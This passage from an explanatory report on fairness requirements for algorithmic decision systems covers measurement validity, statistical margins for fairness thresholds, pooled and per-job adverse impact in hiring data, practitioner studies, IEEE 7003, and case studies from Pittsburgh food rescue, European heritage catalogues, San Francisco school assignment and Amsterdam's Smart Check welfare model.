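- Consequential validity: what happens once people use it? Branch staff might discourage doubtful applicants on public assistance from applying, which would raise the group's approval rate.

The wrong measure can do great harm. Jacobs and Wallach discuss software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how much care each patient needed by predicting what their care would cost. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black.

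Jacobs and Wallach also recommend checking reliability, meaning whether repeated measurements agree when nothing has changed. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a month that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found the fault by changing the start date and recalculating. The lender needs a similar check because its third condition depends on monthly income and people on public assistance may have irregular earnings.

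Fairness is harder to measure than income because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values: whether a score should mean the same thing for every group, or errors should fall equally on each. Presenting it as a disagreement about formulas hid that choice from the people most affected. Construct validity cannot settle which value matters more, but it gives the analyst a reason to return to the interviewees with results. If they see the version with the job condition and say that their complaint still stands, the metric does not measure what they meant, even though the lender passes.

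Researchers have since applied the framework more widely. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to assess language models that grade other models' answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets little attention in AI evaluation. It also credits Jacobs and Wallach with demonstrating that fairness metrics "routinely" measure the wrong thing. That is too strong, because they argued from a few well-known cases and did not survey metrics.

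### How many applicants a threshold needs

Even a valid metric gives an uncertain result when few people apply. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants and approval rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the gap between the rates is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With 100 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, the observed gap will lie within about 14 percentage points of the system's underlying gap in about 95 of 100 samples. This margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.139. An observed 6-point disadvantage for people on public assistance is therefore consistent with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to an 8-point advantage, so a sample of this size is too small to check a ten-point threshold reliably.

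The table shows which observed gaps would clearly meet or break the ten-point threshold, with the whole range within the margin on one side of it.

| Applicants per group | Margin (points) | Clearly meets the threshold | Clearly breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | Only if people on assistance do at least 3.9 points better | Gap above 23.9 |
| 200 | 9.8 | Gap up to 0.2 | Gap above 19.8 |
| 400 | 6.9 | Gap up to 3.1 | Gap above 16.9 |
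| 770 | 5.0 | Gap up to 5.0 | Gap above 15.0 |
| 2,100 | 3.0 | Gap up to 7.0 | Gap above 13.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. A five-point margin takes about 770 people per group, and a three-point margin takes about 2,100. Three points is about the size of the strictest thresholds that lay people chose in the Glasgow sessions. Enlarging only the comparison group helps up to a limit. With 100 people on public assistance, the margin stays above about 10 points however many others apply.

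The lender's figures are less certain than they looked. With 300 people on public assistance and 3,000 others, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 6 points, so the true gap could be as low as 9. After the lender adds the job condition, only 60 recipients remain. Even if 1,500 others remain, the margin is about 12 points, so an observed gap of zero cannot show that the lender meets the threshold.

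The requirement therefore has to state what happens in doubtful cases. If it only compares the observed gap with a ten-point limit, then with 100 people per group, a lender with no underlying gap will fail about 7% of the time, and a lender with a 15-point gap will pass about a quarter of the time. If the lender must show that it clearly meets the limit, nearly every small lender will fail. If the auditor must show that the lender clearly exceeds it, a small lender can keep a 20-point gap for years. A company could reasonably agree to prove that it meets the limit for loans that people badly need and, when there are too few people to tell, have the auditor read individual refusals.

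All this matters when the requirement is about how the system treats applicants in general. If the question is only what happened to last year's applicants, the observed gap is the answer and needs no margin.

### Jobs that pass together and fail separately

A lender could enlarge its sample by pooling data across branches or types of loan, but pooling can hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Such a system could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate.

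They found a less extreme version of this in data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 jobs at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 people already in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations.

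Under US guidance, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (the four-fifths rule) and the difference is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues tested significance with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s₁ is the highest group's rate, s₂ the other group's rate, and p the rate for both groups together. The difference counts if z is at least 1.96.

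| Applicants | Recommended, all jobs pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Jobs with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 0.5% |

Every group easily passed the four-fifths rule in the pooled figures, as pymetrics' researchers had reported. When each job was checked separately, about one in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these jobs as often as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended.

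*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes how the company pymetrics tested each model against the four-fifths rule before delivering it to a client. The people who applied for a job may have differed from the people in the test data, so a requirement should cover real applicants as well as the data available before launch.

Testing each job separately can also miss a disparity when too few people apply. Suppose a model recommends 12 of 30 Black applicants (40%) and 116 of 200 white applicants (58%) for one job. The ratio is 0.69, but z is only 1.85, so the job passes. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z is 2.62 and the job fails. Running hundreds of tests creates the opposite problem, since some jobs will fail by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, the share of jobs with adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. They still expect their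 figures to be too low, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and they left out jobs where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it.

Pooling is also a problem in the rules. Bommasani and colleagues report that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software does not distinguish figures pooled across jobs from figures for each job. A team that adopts the four-fifths rule should also record it as the team's own limit, because a 2025 executive order cast doubt on the future of the legal theory behind the rule.

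Testing every job separately would still miss some harms. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if each job's decision were independent. A single employer cannot see this pattern in its own records, so a requirement about it would have to apply to the company that supplies the models.

### What teams do with fairness requirements

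Few teams come close to this level of detail. In 2019, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 machine-learning practitioners and surveyed 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary of the results, researchers were concentrating on correcting algorithms and numerical metrics, while practitioners cared more about collecting data and about checking systems when little demographic information is available.

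In a study from December 2025, Boufaied and colleagues examined how fairness requirements are handled throughout a project. They asked 15 open questions of 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries, and used thematic analysis on the answers. Many participants at first confused fairness with accuracy. One maintained that a model was fair if it was more than 80% accurate on a Covid-19 dataset. But a model can be 80% accurate overall while being right for 90% of a large group and only 50% of a group one-third the size.

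Ten participants said they had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and some relied on what people said in meetings. Eleven used shared platforms such as Jira, a program for tracking tasks. Only three used explicit fairness metrics. Eleven relied on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, and 12 evaluated fairness little or not at all. Ten collected requirements by consulting stakeholders or experts, but the examples they gave were mostly supervisors, clients and colleagues rather than the people the algorithms make decisions about.

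When fairness conflicted with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, for example by delivering on time and telling the customer which problems remained. Four put it first and would extend a deadline for it. Sixteen also put new features ahead of fairness, and one called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". The manager with perhaps the most thorough process, which included reporting results by gender, age and region, said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". This is a practical reason to write the requirement down, though a team can still drop a written requirement to meet a deadline.

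The study relies on participants' accounts of their own work, and they averaged only about four and a half years of experience. Boufaied and colleagues found no clear differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and conclude that the weaknesses are industry-wide. But with only 26 people spread over so many countries, they could easily have missed such differences.

Practitioners' own publications show a similar pattern. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) selected 65 reports, blog posts and technical articles and took 686 passages from them. Of the passages about managing fairness, 55 concerned training models and reducing their bias, 31 monitoring, 30 data, and only 14 requirements and policy principles. The review shows what people choose to publish, which may differ from what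 they do. It is also not independent confirmation of the interview study, because all three researchers worked on both.

The way software engineers define fairness may partly explain this. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 works from fields such as law and sociology. All 45 reviews defined fairness by the distribution of results, and 19 also included how a system reaches its decisions. The works from other fields put more weight on history, inequality and power. A software team's specification may therefore have no place for an interviewee's complaint about having no chance to negotiate.

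Who is on the team could matter too. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software students 24 user stories for a loan system. A user story is a short description of a feature from the point of view of someone who wants it. Eight stories promoted fairness, eight were neutral, and eight threatened fairness, such as one that would have the system flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair gave every story a priority from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high).

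| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQ member (13 pairs) | Both heterosexual (14 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting stories rated 4 (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-threatening stories rated 1 (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Promoting stories rated 1 or threatening stories rated 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The title overstates these results. The diverse pairs rejected more of the threatening stories but gave top priority to fewer of the promoting ones. The differences are small, and Magalhães and colleagues did not test them statistically because there were so few pairs. They also chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing that it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. A more striking pattern is that both groups rejected more than half of the threatening stories but gave top priority to only about a quarter of the promoting ones. UnBias had likewise found that people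 could say what was unfair more easily than what was fair.

### A planned tool and a published standard

Ramadan and colleagues propose software to help engineers write and check fairness requirements. They would first build a machine-readable glossary and a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. For lending, the graph might link postcode to ethnicity, because postcode can be a proxy for it, and income to the reasons that justify using it. A tool called FairReq would then help the engineer fill in a template sentence with details such as who is protected and how fairness is defined. A second tool, FairCheck, would check the system's design and code against that requirement.

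This could catch the vague loan requirement early, because an engineer could not leave the definition blank. But the 2025 paper describes only a plan, without a working tool or a test on engineers. An earlier method, MBFair, can check software designs automatically, but only for individual fairness and only in systems built from explicit if-then rules, so it can't check machine learning systems. The plan also relies on knowledge from research and laws, so an analyst would still have to add what applicants consider a good reason for refusal.

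Teams can use IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. According to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, Ansgar Koene of UnBias chaired the group that developed the standard over seven years, and Liz Dowthwaite was its secretary. IEEE (2025) lists Gerlinde Weger as the group's chair when the standard was published in January 2025.

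The standard centres on a "bias profile". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the recommended work as identifying stakeholders, documenting considerations about bias and creating this profile. In IEEE SA's *The Bias Against Bias*, written before the standard was published, Weger called for a "true stakeholder overview" and thought a more diverse team would probably have noticed that a facial recognition system failed for some people. The IEEE working group also distinguishes harmful bias from productive bias, which a team introduces on purpose to improve results. Favouring people with good payment records is a productive bias for a lender, and the profile would be a natural place to explain the reason for it.

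The standard also covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to state the limits within which an algorithm works, and how to keep users from misreading its output. For the lender, those limits would include the $10,000 maximum, and a branch that used the software for mortgages would be outside them. Someone would still have to set a threshold and decide whether three years in a job is a good reason. A lender could record all seven choices in its profile, along with who made each one and which applicants disagreed, so that an auditor could question the choices later.

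## Projects that went from consultation to a working system

A team can record what people want and still build something else. Four projects, at different stages, allow at least a partial comparison of what people wanted with what the teams built. They concern food donations, museum catalogues, school places and welfare applications.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

The charity 412 Food Rescue collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. In 2017 one manager, helped by an intern, chose who got each donation. She admitted that she might favour places that were easy to reach by phone, or where "a kid smiled at me". The charity wanted an algorithm to share out the food more evenly.

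Lee, Kim and Lizarondo (2017), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, interviewed 31 people (the paper lists 26), including donors, volunteers, staff at recipient organisations and clients of a food pantry. Lizarondo worked for the charity. Participants first said what they thought was fair, then discussed three rules:

- Efficiency: the nearest organisation gets the donation.
- Equality: every organisation has the same chance, and the program picks one at random.
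- Equity: the program picks at random, but organisations in greater need have a higher chance.

All five clients preferred equity. Three of the five volunteers preferred equality, and another volunteer feared that prioritising efficiency would exclude Black neighbourhoods, which were far from the donors. Most recipient organisations preferred equity at first, but three of them then refused to rank needs. "I don't know whose hunger is more important to address," one said.

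People also had expectations that none of the rules covered. Recipient organisations wanted donations at regular intervals, some donors wanted the manager to be able to overrule the algorithm, and one volunteer avoided certain areas because she brought her son along.

Two years later, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) built the algorithm with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors (one couple took part together).

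1. The researchers took eight factors from the interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. They left out addresses, which might have revealed clients' race and invited prejudice.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. A program found the weights that best explained the answers.
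3. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rule and compared it with the learned one. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the program combines the rankings.
5. A member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the decision.

Each model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + …

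Suppose one participant's weights are −0.1 for each minute of travel and 0.05 for each percentage point of poverty. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores −0.5, and one 20 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty scores 0, so this participant's model ranks the second higher.

The program combines the rankings using the Borda count. With three organisations, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Nearly all participants thought the groups should have different amounts of influence, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In this invented example, everyone within a group agrees.

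| | Votes | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Volunteers | 19 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Donors | 11 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Points | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

The pantry wins although only the volunteers ranked it first. If only first-place votes counted, the shelter would win with the staff's 46 votes. The charity's three employees shared those votes, so each employee's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

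Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the staff's. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
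| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than staff had, favoured poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. Choosing at random would have spread donations more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas. The comparison with staff probably overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the staff's figures reflect real obstacles, such as an organisation that didn't answer the phone. The simulation ruled out organisations that were closed or could not take the type of food, but it did not test whether a volunteer would agree to make the trip.

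The result met the expectation of a more even distribution, at least on paper, and kept a person in charge. The algorithm considered the time since the last donation, but it is unclear whether it met the wish for regular deliveries, because Lee and colleagues reported totals, not the gaps between deliveries. Participants generally thought that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, but one volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

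The clients who ate the donated food had no votes, although one client had suggested in 2017 that people vote on which factors should count. The researchers explained that the charity had no contact details for clients, and that clients knew little about how donations reached them. Staff at recipient organisations therefore spoke for them. These staff may have been poor substitutes, because some had been reluctant to rank needs in the earlier interviews, while every client had wanted need to count.

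In 2019, Lee and colleagues were still planning to put the algorithm into use. Food Rescue Hero, a platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue, now suggests recipients partly by how long they have waited and leaves the decision to people. Ridge, writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that sites in the lowest quarter for deliveries have since received twice as many. Some of that rise may have happened anyway, because sites often recover after an unusually bad spell. Ridge does not mention stakeholders' models or votes, so the report isn't evidence that the 2019 voting system was put into use.

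### Offensive words in heritage catalogues

Museums and archives often hold catalogue entries that describe people in words now considered offensive. The European DE-BIAS project set out to build a tool to find such words and explain the problem. Many of the entries reach the public through Europeana, a website of collections from across Europe. Organisations called aggregators collect the entries from museums and pass them to Europeana.

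*D3.1 User Requirements in the Form of User Stories and Epics* (Taes and Truyen, 2023) sets out what the tool should do. An epic describes a general need, and user stories divide it into specific wishes. An acceptance criterion defines what must be possible for the team to consider a story complete. The table shows these steps for two needs.

| Need (epic) | User story | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
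| A visitor to Europeana wants to explore collections where respectful language matters | The site should warn me about language problems so that I can decide whether to open a record | The site alerts the user to any language problems, and the user can read on or choose another item |
| A museum wants to check its own records for bias | I need to be sure that the service keeps no copies of my data, which may be sensitive | The user can delete the files after processing |

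The criterion in the second row is weaker than the story, because the service can pass even if it keeps files that a museum employee forgot to delete. A criterion that matched the need would require the service to delete every file itself, for example within an hour of finishing.

The first criterion seems to match the story, but "any language problems" is too broad to test. The planned tool would reduce words to their dictionary form, look for them in a list of contentious terms, and discard matches that are part of a name, so it would not flag "colored" in "National Association for the Advancement of Colored People". A tester could check that the site warns about every listed term outside a name, but this check would miss harmful words that are not on the list. A stricter criterion could have members of the affected communities label 500 records and require the tool to flag at least 90%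 of the records they found harmful and at most 5% of the rest.

The project's own partners, mainly aggregators, supplied and approved the needs. They also wrote the visitor's story, so it shows what professionals thought visitors wanted. This may explain why so many of the stories concern reports and file formats. Someone from a community that a catalogue entry insults might have asked for the museum to change the entry, but the visitor in the story only gets a warning.

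Small technical limits can also affect whether a need is met. In 2023 the Europeana test area could process only 1,000 records at a time. An aggregator with 5,000 records would have to submit five batches before a report of "no issues" covered the whole collection. The 2023 document describes plans that the partners expected to revise, so it can't show whether the finished tool satisfied its users.

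### School places in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district let families rank any of its public schools and used an algorithm to assign places. When a school had too many applicants, some children had priority, including those with a sibling there and those from areas with low test scores. The designers of such systems hoped to promote equity by no longer requiring children to attend the nearest school.

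Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied the system using Value Sensitive Design, which includes asking the people affected. They found that its assumptions about families' priorities, constraints and goals were often wrong, especially for families with less money and time. By then the district had voted to replace the algorithm because it was not promoting equity in practice.

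An algorithm can follow families' rankings and still place a child in a school that doesn't meet the family's needs. In an invented example, two families want a school that gives extra help with reading. One visits ten schools and ranks the best match first. The other has a single parent who works evenings and has no car, so she lists the two schools on her bus route without visiting either. Both children get their first choice. The district records both families as satisfied, although the second child's school may offer no help with reading.

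No change to how the algorithm processes rankings would fix this, because the problem arises before the family fills in the form. An analyst would have had to ask how families choose schools, as well as which schools they prefer. The resulting requirements might cover school buses or evening visits. They might also include an outcome check, such as whether children from poorer areas get into schools with reading support as often as other children do.

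### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and avoid bias. It trained a model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that did not include gender or nationality.

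In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, 15 people who included welfare recipients and their advocates. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the members' comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But the city continued the experiment despite the council's main advice, given in March 2022, to stop it. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

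Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all the people in each group for investigation. The city chose this "false positive share" to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model failed to meet this and other definitions of fairness.

| | Not Dutch | Dutch |
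|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's definition) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

A model can meet the city's definition and still be more likely to flag innocent people in one group than in the other. Based on the second and third rows, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the city's test would show no gap. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model would flag 35% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. Applicants who had filled in the form correctly might care more about that gap than the one the city tested for.

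The city reweighted the training data to reduce the measured bias. Suppose past investigators found problems with 60 of 100 applicants with non-Western nationalities and 40 of 100 with Western ones. In a common version of the method, each of the 60 non-Western applicants with problems counts as 0.83 of a person and each of the 40 without problems counts as 1.25, which makes 50 on each side. For the Western applicants, the 40 with problems count as 1.25 each and the 60 without count as 0.83, so nationality no longer predicts problems in the weighted training data.

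This nearly closed the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap in error rates between full-time parents and others. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The city, however, wrote on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot,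 so neither account can be based on the model and caseworkers screening the same applications.

The size of the pilot also matters. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of people overall, a 22% difference would mean that about 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men were wrongly flagged. That three-point gap is within the 3.5-point margin of error. If the model wrongly flagged 30% overall, the gap would be six points and the margin 4.5, which would be much stronger evidence of a real difference. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

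In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on consultants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that one can only really establish afterwards whether it occurred. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who would not have met its standard either. Its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

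The Participation Council got the outcome it wanted about 20 months after asking for it. Its advice may have contributed, but the city gave a narrower reason than the council had. The city would have accepted a model with no measurable bias, but the council would still have objected to using people's data this way to find so few cases of fraud.

### Whether people can say no

Critics had described this problem before Amsterdam presented its plan to the Participation Council. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any of the Choices?*, used school assignment to argue that satisfying individual preferences can get in the way of justice when good places are scarce. Parents can rank the schools on the form, but they can't use it to ask for a better school nearby. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing",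 in which involving people makes a project look legitimate without giving them real influence. They also objected to projects that take people's time and knowledge and give little back.

The criticism only partly applies to Amsterdam. The Participation Council asked whether the system should be built, and its advice changed the design, but it had no power to make the city stop. Some members of the elected city council also had little say. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin.

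Consultation without a veto can still be useful. Fontes and Jansen (2025), in *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities*, argue from work in Amsterdam that participation lets people deliberate about values and trade-offs. The removal of age from Smart Check is a modest example of what such advice can achieve. But the council's letter objected to the whole system, so removing one feature does not answer it.

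A right to refuse would deal with the criticism most directly. People have stopped algorithms, as parents and teachers did in St. Paul. In Boston, according to Lee and colleagues, community resistance led the city to abandon software for setting school start times. The software was meant to reduce racial disparities, but it ignored other things that mattered to families. These cases show that refusal can stop a system, but not that people were better off afterwards.

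A veto also has drawbacks. Fifteen council members may not represent Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and blocking an algorithm leaves the existing process in place, with whatever bias it has. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, answered that the group had always called the existing process discriminatory too. A reasonable compromise would be for elected representatives to hear advice from the people affected, vote before development starts, and publish their reasons if they go against that advice. The vote should also cover how to correct the existing process.

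Paying participants makes it easier for them to take part and treats their contribution as work. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, but eight of the 23 participants dropped out after the first session or two because their schedules or jobs changed. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers had recruited through the charity's email list, so payment could not bring in people who didn't receive the invitation. The study did not compare paid and unpaid participants, so it can't show how much difference the money made.

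Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi recommend continued involvement, which could catch problems that appear only in use. Smart Check's bias, for example, changed direction between the tests and the pilot, and by then the Participation Council had withdrawn. If welfare recipients had helped to choose what to monitor, someone might have asked about parents. However, none of the four projects tested whether involvement after launch makes a system fairer.

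Amsterdam's later changes show how much the terms of participation matter. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), which abolished the Participation Council, states that the arrangement was not working properly. The rules for its successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), provide for a capped expense allowance and staff support. The new council can give unsolicited advice, which the city must explicitly consider if it arrives on time but doesn't have to follow. The city also appoints the members. The rules bar former members of the Participation Council in order to give others a turn, but this also excludes the people who know most about Smart Check. An amendment from October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), requires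 that welfare clients or representatives of their organisations hold at least six of the council's seats, which number at most twelve.

Reserving seats makes sense because other people misjudge recipients' views. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers reward them for accurate guesses. It also found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of such systems. A team should therefore not expect to win people over by offering appeals instead of a say in whether to build the system.

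The people affected could also choose the project. Young argues in *Participatory AI* that communities should direct technology towards the problems they identify. In Amsterdam, van der Vliet and other advocates pointed to the rising cost of living and the duty to document every change in a recipient's circumstances. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city against Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That system would also need fairness criteria, but a false positive might lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.
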